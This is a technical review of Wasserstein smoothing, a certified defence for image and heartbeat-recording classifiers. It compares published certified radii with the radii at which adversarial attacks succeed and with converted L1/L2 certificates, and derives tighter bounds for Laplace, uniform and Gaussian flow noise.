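
Levine and Feizi attacked the smoothed classifiers that had the largest median certificates, which use σ = 0.01 on MNIST and σ = 0.0002 on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, these classifiers were considerably more accurate under attack than an undefended network. On MNIST, the smoothed classifier was also more accurate at every attack radius than two other defences that Wong and colleagues had tried. One rounds each pixel to black or white before classification, and the other is a network with an L∞ certificate.

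Wasserstein smoothing compares less favourably with adversarial training. On MNIST, it was more accurate than the adversarially trained network of Wong and colleagues at small radii and less accurate at large ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was more robust. Levine and Feizi suggest combining the two defences by training the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed classifier, but warn that this would take a lot of computing time.

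With the settings of Wong and colleagues, the MNIST attack starts with a ball of radius 0.3. This is 23 times the median certified radius and 15 times the largest radius, 0.0203, that any image could be certified for at this noise level with 10,000 copies. The experiment therefore gives no information about attacks limited to radii between 0.02 and 0.3.

On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack succeeded was two orders of magnitude larger than the median certified radius. A factor of exactly 100 would put the median attack radius at about 1.3. It should be above 0.5, because the attack fools an undefended network on half of the images at about that radius and the smoothed classifier did better. It should be below 2, because the attack stops at about that radius. The true factor should therefore lie between roughly 40 and 150.

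In the published version of their paper, Levine and Feizi responded to this gap by calling for better certificates and more effective attacks, and stronger attacks appeared within months.

### What more accurate attacks suggest

At radii near the certified ones, the 2019 attack finds few adversarial examples, even on an undefended network. Wu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.001, about 4.5 times the best median certified radius. With its original settings, the attack reduced accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.0%, whereas an attack using dual projection reduced it to 30.3%.

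The table compares the certified radii with the smallest radii in those tests. The two sets of radii are comparable because both groups scale images the same way and use the straight-line ground distance.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best median certified radius | 0.0132 | 0.000223 |
| Largest certifiable radius in that setting | 0.0203 | 0.00041 |
| Smallest radius in the tests of Wu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.001 |
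| That radius divided by the median certificate | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Undefended network under projected Sinkhorn, original settings (%) | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| Undefended network under dual projection (%) | 63.4 | 30.3 |
| Network trained on Frank-Wolfe, under the most damaging attack (%) | 92.5 | 76.8 |

The attacked networks are not smoothed, so the factors of 7.6 and 4.5 do not measure the gap for Wasserstein smoothing. A smoothed classifier might withstand much larger perturbations than an undefended network. Still, ordinary networks fail on many images within ten times the certified radius, so the certificates are closer to practical attacks than a factor of 100 suggests.

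On CIFAR-10, dual projection lowers an undefended network's accuracy from 94.8% with no attack to 30.3% at a radius of 0.001. Interpolating between these figures suggests that the network would keep 70% to 80% accuracy at a radius of 0.000223. Wasserstein smoothing proves robustness at that radius for only half of the images. The network trained on Frank-Wolfe attacks still labels 76.8% of images correctly at 0.001, almost as many as the smoothed classifier labels correctly with no attack.

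Unlike the certificate, those higher figures could fall when someone finds a better attack, as happened to the MNIST network trained on projected Sinkhorn.

One published attack on MNIST finds adversarial examples for some images at distances smaller than the median radius certified by smoothing. Hu, Salman and colleagues attacked the network that Wong and colleagues had trained. At a radius of 10 divided by the number of pixels, or about 0.0128, accuracy fell from 100% to 90%. At twice that radius it fell to 85%, while the 2019 attack left it at 100%.

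Nobody seems to have published an accurate attack on a Wasserstein-smoothed image classifier. Wu and colleagues didn't test any smoothed networks. Hu, Salman and colleagues mention that Levine and Feizi's attack clips pixel values unsafely, as the 2019 attack does, but they didn't attack the defence.

An attacker could combine the existing tools fairly easily, because the softened classifier provides the pixel derivatives that dual projection needs. Dual projection also works with small steps, and Hu, Salman and colleagues found that limiting each step to half the radius helps at radii below about 0.06.

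It is hard to predict how much such an attack would reduce the radius. On an undefended MNIST network, the improvements by Hu, Salman and colleagues reduced the average attack radius by a factor of 3.3. If the same factor applied to the smoothed classifier, its median attack radius would fall from about 1.3 to 0.4, still 30 times the certified radius. The reduction could be much larger, as it was for the network trained on projected Sinkhorn. For now, the distance from a typical MNIST image to its nearest adversarial example under smoothing could be anywhere between 0.0132 and about 1.3.

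### A test on heartbeat recordings

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wenjie Wang, Li Xiong and Jian Lou applied Wasserstein smoothing to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Each recording is a single row of values, so the flows run only between neighbouring points in time. The method should suit such data, because only one list of flows can produce each change and the certified radius doesn't have to be divided by √2.

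The attack first clips each altered recording to an L∞ ball, then uses gradient descent to bring it within the Wasserstein limit. It fooled undefended networks on up to 62% of recordings in one dataset, 74% in another and 100% in a third, depending on the network and the limits.

In the first test of the defence, Wang, Xiong and Lou measured certified accuracy at σ = 0.01, averaging scores over 100 noisy copies. They report that it can reach 100% at radii below 0.01, then falls as the radius grows and levels off beyond 0.1. The 100% is puzzling because certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and their undefended networks labelled 83% to 99.3% of recordings correctly. They may have counted only recordings that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly.

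The results at larger radii are also doubtful as certificates. Even if all 100 copies voted for the same class, the binomial bound at 95% confidence would be 0.970, which gives a radius of 0.0124. Certifying a radius of 0.1 at this noise level would require showing that fewer than one noisy copy in about two trillion gets a different label. Wang, Xiong and Lou seem to have put the average score into the formula without a confidence bound.

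For the second test, they raised σ to 0.1 and ran the smoothed classifier on recordings that had fooled the undefended network, so accuracy without the defence was zero. Smoothing recovered some correct labels when the Wasserstein distance was small. Beyond 0.06, which was also the largest certified radius, the gain was limited and stopped changing. When the attack's L∞ limit was 0.2 instead of 0.1, smoothing helped very little at any distance. Wang, Xiong and Lou conclude that the defence had limited success on both measures and that time series need a certificate designed for them.

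The test may have been too easy because the attack targeted the undefended networks rather than the smoothed classifier. It may also have been too hard, because the networks performed poorly under the noise. At σ = 0.1, a largest certified radius of 0.06 corresponds to an average score of only about 0.85. Wang, Xiong and Lou do not mention retraining the networks on noisy recordings, and Lecuyer and colleagues had found almost no certified accuracy on images without that step. The three datasets also contain only 23, 100 and 500 training recordings.

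## How do the radii compare with Lp certificates, and could better noise enlarge them?

Ordinary L1 certificates published in 2020 and 2021 imply larger Wasserstein radii on CIFAR-10 than Wasserstein smoothing achieved. The best of them covers half of the test images at a radius of at least 0.000325, compared with 0.000223 for Wasserstein smoothing. The L1 certificates use better noise and tighter formulas, and some of these improvements would also work in flow space. A tighter formula alone would raise the best published radii by about 70% with the same networks and votes.

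### Why the raw numbers are not comparable

Against an attacker who only moves brightness, an L2 radius of 0.5 and a Wasserstein radius of 0.000223 are about equally strong guarantees. The first number is about 2,200 times as large mostly because the L2 radius is in ordinary pixel values, while the Wasserstein radius is relative to the image's total brightness, which is about 1,450 for an average CIFAR-10 image. Dividing 0.5 by (√2 × 1,450) converts it to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.00024.

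The two certificates also cover different sets of images, because only the L2 certificate allows changes in total brightness. An Lp certificate can therefore be converted into a Wasserstein certificate, but not the other way around.

### Converting published certificates

An L1 radius of R guarantees a Wasserstein radius of R divided by twice the image's total brightness. A CIFAR-10 image's total brightness is at most 3,072, the value for an entirely white image, so the guaranteed Wasserstein radius is always at least R/6,144.

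The next table gives this minimum and an estimate for an average image. Both are calculated from published Lp results and do not appear in the papers themselves. The Laplace and uniform results come from Yang and colleagues, who added the noise directly to the pixels. The deterministic result comes from Levine and Feizi's *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021), and the L2 result comes from Hu and colleagues (2026).

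| Method | Published certified accuracy | W1 radius, average image | W1 radius, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise on pixels | 61% at L1 radius 0.5 | 0.00017 | 0.000081 |
| Laplace noise on pixels | 39% at L1 radius 1.0 | 0.00034 | 0.000162 |
| Uniform noise on pixels | 51% at L1 radius 1.5 | 0.00052 | 0.000244 |
| Deterministic smoothing of pixels | 51% at L1 radius 2.0 | 0.00069 | 0.000325 |
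| Lipschitz network | 56% at L2 radius 0.42 | 0.00021 | 0.000097 |
| Wasserstein smoothing | 50% at W1 radius 0.000223 | 0.000223 | 0.000223 |

For uniform noise and deterministic smoothing, even the minimum radius exceeds the radius from Wasserstein smoothing, so the ranking does not depend on image brightness. The uniform-noise certificates also hold with 99.9% confidence, compared with 95% for Wasserstein smoothing.

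The conversion assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. In their 2021 paper, Levine and Feizi repeated the uniform-noise experiments on that scale and certified 50.7% of images at radius 1.5, which matches the 51% in the table.

Part of the larger radius comes from accepting lower accuracy. In the repeated experiments, the classifier behind the uniform-noise figure labelled 73.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 77.6% for Wasserstein smoothing. With less noise, uniform smoothing labelled 78.7% correctly and certified 58.4% at L1 radius 1.0, or about 0.00034 on an average image. It still certified more images than Wasserstein smoothing, and at a larger estimated radius, at about equal clean accuracy.

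Differences in training may explain some of this. Yang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network and certified each image with 100,000 noisy copies. In 2019, Levine and Feizi used network designs from Wong and colleagues and certified each image with 10,000.

The Lipschitz network reaches about the same estimated radius as Wasserstein smoothing and has a much higher clean accuracy (92.7%), but it is much newer and used extra training data.

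Neither L1 paper includes tests on MNIST. A classifier would need a median L1 radius of about 2.7 to match the Wasserstein radius of 0.0132 on an average digit.

### A tighter formula for Laplace noise

The formula that Levine and Feizi used in 2019 understates what Laplace noise can guarantee. It allows for an attack that divides the leading class's share by some factor and multiplies the combined share of the other classes by the same factor. If the leading share is 0.995, the two shares become equal at a factor of about 14, when each would be about 0.07. That is impossible because the shares must add up to 1.

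A better argument follows only the other classes. Together they start with a share of 1 − p, and a shift of size ρ in flow space can multiply this by at most exp(√2ρ/σ). The leading class keeps its majority as long as the result stays below one half. Solving for ρ gives

ρ = (σ/√2) · ln(1/(2(1 − p)))

for the L1 ground distance, and (σ/2) · ln(1/(2(1 − p))) for the straight-line distance. Yang and colleagues credit this bound to Teng, Lee and Yuan (2019). They also prove that it is tight for L1, so no formula that uses only p can guarantee a larger L1 radius with Laplace noise.

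With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the other classes start with a combined probability of 0.005, which can grow by a factor of 100 before it reaches one half. The straight-line radius is 0.005 × ln 100, or about 0.0230. The 2019 formula gives 0.0132, so the new radius is 1.74 times as large. The ratio approaches 2 as p approaches 1, and the advantage disappears as p falls to one half.

We can use this formula in the flow theorem without any other change, because only the last step of the proof uses a particular L1 guarantee. We can calculate the vote share from each published median radius, then recompute the radius with this formula.

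| Dataset and σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Published median radius | Recomputed median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.005 | 98.7 | 0.0101 | 0.0186 |
| MNIST, 0.01 | 98.0 | 0.0132 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | 94.0 | 0.0095 | 0.0135 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0001 | 83.4 | 0.000179 | 0.00032 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0002 | 77.6 | 0.000223 | 0.00038 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0005 | 68.8 | 0.000209 | 0.00029 |

The pixel-noise baseline on MNIST improves by a similar factor, from 0.0062 to 0.0112, so flow noise keeps its twofold lead there.

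The recomputed radii also allow a fairer comparison between flow noise and pixel noise on CIFAR-10, since both now use Laplace noise and the tight formula. Interpolating between the two Laplace results in the first table gives a median L1 radius of about 0.75 for pixel noise, which converts to a Wasserstein radius of 0.00026 on an average image. The median for flow noise is 0.00038, about 1.5 times as large. The conversion formulas alone would account for a factor of 1.41, so flow noise may do little to improve the votes on colour photographs, although it does improve them on digits.

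### Uniform noise

Suppose the noise on each flow is equally likely to take any value between −λ and λ. The noisy lists then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If an attacker shifts one flow by a, a fraction a/(2λ) of the shifted cube lies outside the original. For a shift of several flows, these fractions add up to at most ρ/(2λ), where ρ is the L1 norm of the shift. No class's share can change by more than this, so the leading class keeps its majority up to

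ρ = 2λ(p − 1/2)

Lee and colleagues proposed this guarantee in 2019. Uniform noise has standard deviation σ = λ/√3, so the straight-line radius in flow space would be √6 · σ · (p − 1/2).

At σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, this gives 0.0121, less than the original Laplace formula. Uniform noise gives a larger radius than the tight Laplace formula only when p is below about 0.94. Its radius cannot exceed about 1.22σ, and it would reach that limit only if every possible noisy copy got the same label.

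In pixel space, uniform noise still did far better than Laplace noise in practice. Yang and colleagues certified 51% of CIFAR-10 images at L1 radius 1.5 with uniform noise and 24% with Laplace noise. They attribute most of the gain to training, because their convolutional networks labelled more noisy images correctly under uniform noise than under Laplace noise of the same σ. A simple fully connected network labelled noisy images equally well under both, and its certified accuracy improved less with uniform noise.

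This advantage may not carry over to flows. When Yang and colleagues rotated the noise, so that each pixel received a mixture of many independent values, the difference in accuracy vanished. Flow noise is also mixed, though less thoroughly, with each interior pixel receiving noise from four flows. Summing four values makes uniform and Laplace noise more alike.

If networks were equally accurate under uniform and Laplace flow noise, the best median radius for uniform noise on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.00042, at σ = 0.0005, based on the published vote shares. That is only slightly larger than the recomputed Laplace radius of 0.00038, and clean accuracy would be about nine percentage points lower.

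### Do loops make the bound loose?

The L1 guarantee does not account for the fact that flows around a loop leave the image unchanged. Its worst case is a classifier whose answer depends on a single noisy flow, such as whether the flow between two particular pixels exceeds a threshold. Such a classifier can exist for a single row of pixels, because every flow can be computed from the image. On a grid, adding flow around a loop through the two pixels changes the flow between them but not the image, so a classifier whose only input is the image cannot depend on that flow alone. The true radius may therefore be larger than even the tight Laplace formula gives.

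It is hard to calculate how much larger, but Gaussian noise gives a simpler case in which loops clearly help. The Gaussian guarantee depends on the L2 norm of the shift in flow space, and the proof may use whichever list of flows has the smallest norm. Suppose an attacker moves an amount m between adjacent pixels. The direct flow has an L2 norm of m. The same image results from sending three quarters of m directly and one quarter around the other three sides of a 2 × 2 block. The norm is then

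m · √(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ≈ 0.87m

Longer moves have an even smaller norm for their length. For a diagonal move, sending half of the mass each way gives a norm of m, while the straight-line distance is 1.41. For a move of two pixels to the right, the norm is 1.41m and the distance is 2. The norm never exceeds 0.87, or √3/2, times the mass times the straight-line distance. With Gaussian flow noise, the certificate would therefore apply to the straight-line distance directly, without the division by √2 that the L1 certificates need:

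ρ₂ = (2/√3) · σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. The next table compares the straight-line radii from all four formulas at σ = 0.01.

| Noise on the flows | Radius at p = 0.8 | Radius at p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 2019 formula | 0.0035 | 0.0132 |
| Laplace, tight formula | 0.0046 | 0.0230 |
| Uniform | 0.0073 | 0.0121 |
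| Gaussian, using loops | 0.0097 | 0.0297 |

The Gaussian figures come from a theoretical calculation, not an experiment. The actual gain would depend on how well networks classify images under Gaussian flow noise. This noise would have the same variance and correlations between pixels as Laplace flow noise of equal σ, so a large drop in accuracy seems unlikely.

### Deterministic smoothing

The largest converted radius in the first table comes from a method that does not sample at all. It starts by choosing a random split point for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2λ. It then replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part of the 0-to-1 range that contains it. With a split at 0.6, for example, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and a pixel of 0.7 becomes 0.8. If the split point is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its value. (Smaller values of λ require several splits.)

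Two images produce different results only if a split point falls between their values at some pixel. For a pixel that changes by a, this happens with probability a/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all pixels gives the same guarantee as for uniform noise.

The sum is a valid bound even if the split points depend on one another, so a single random number can set all of them, with a fixed offset for each pixel. Because image files store only 256 brightness levels, the number of cases is limited, with about 3,090 at the highest noise level tested. The program runs the network on every case to get the exact vote shares, so the certificate holds with certainty. At that noise level, this took Levine and Feizi 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 copies.

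Their experiments apply the method to pixels and L1 attacks. Applying it to flows would be harder, again because of loops. Additive noise gives the same noisy images whichever list of flows describes the original, but splitting changes the entries of the list, so different lists for the same image can lead to different votes. Rounding would not be a problem, because an image with whole brightness levels always has a list of flows in whole levels from a reference image with the same total.

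A developer could fix a rule that assigns one list to each image, but nearby images might then get very different lists. Suppose the rule for a 2 × 2 image uses only three of the four adjacent pairs. Moving 0.1 of the mass across the unused pair then requires a flow of 0.1 through each of the other three. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, but the lists differ by 0.3, so the certified radius falls to a third. On an MNIST image, a rule that moves mass between rows only along the left edge could turn a one-pixel move into 55 steps. Spreading each move over several routes reduces the loss but does not remove it. In the 2 × 2 case, the factor drops from 3 to 1.5.

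A single row of values has no loops, so the method would apply without this loss to one-dimensional signals such as heartbeat recordings, once they are rounded to fixed levels.

Additive uniform noise avoids the problem with loops, but its guarantee fails if a single random number replaces the independent draws. Levine and Feizi show this with two pixels and a classifier that tests whether the first is more than 0.4 brighter than the second. Adding the same noise to both pixels never changes the classifier's output, so the smoothed score is 1 for pixel values (0.8, 0.2) and 0 for (0.6, 0.4), although the uniform guarantee with λ = 0.5 would allow a drop of only 0.4.

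### Different amounts of noise on different flows

In 2025, Hong and colleagues extended the standard guarantees, including the tight Laplace and uniform formulas, to noise whose scale varies between entries. They also cover correlated noise made by applying an invertible matrix to independent noise. Flow noise on a grid does not meet this condition, because many lists of flows produce the same image, so the separate flow theorem is still needed.

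Within flow space, however, varying the noise scale could reduce the loss from converting to straight-line distance. A developer could add flows between diagonal neighbours and give them noise with a standard deviation of σ/√2, because a diagonal step is √2 times as long. At the same vote share, this would increase the straight-line radius by 31%. The noise on an interior pixel would rise by 22%, from 2σ to about 2.45σ, which could lower the vote share.
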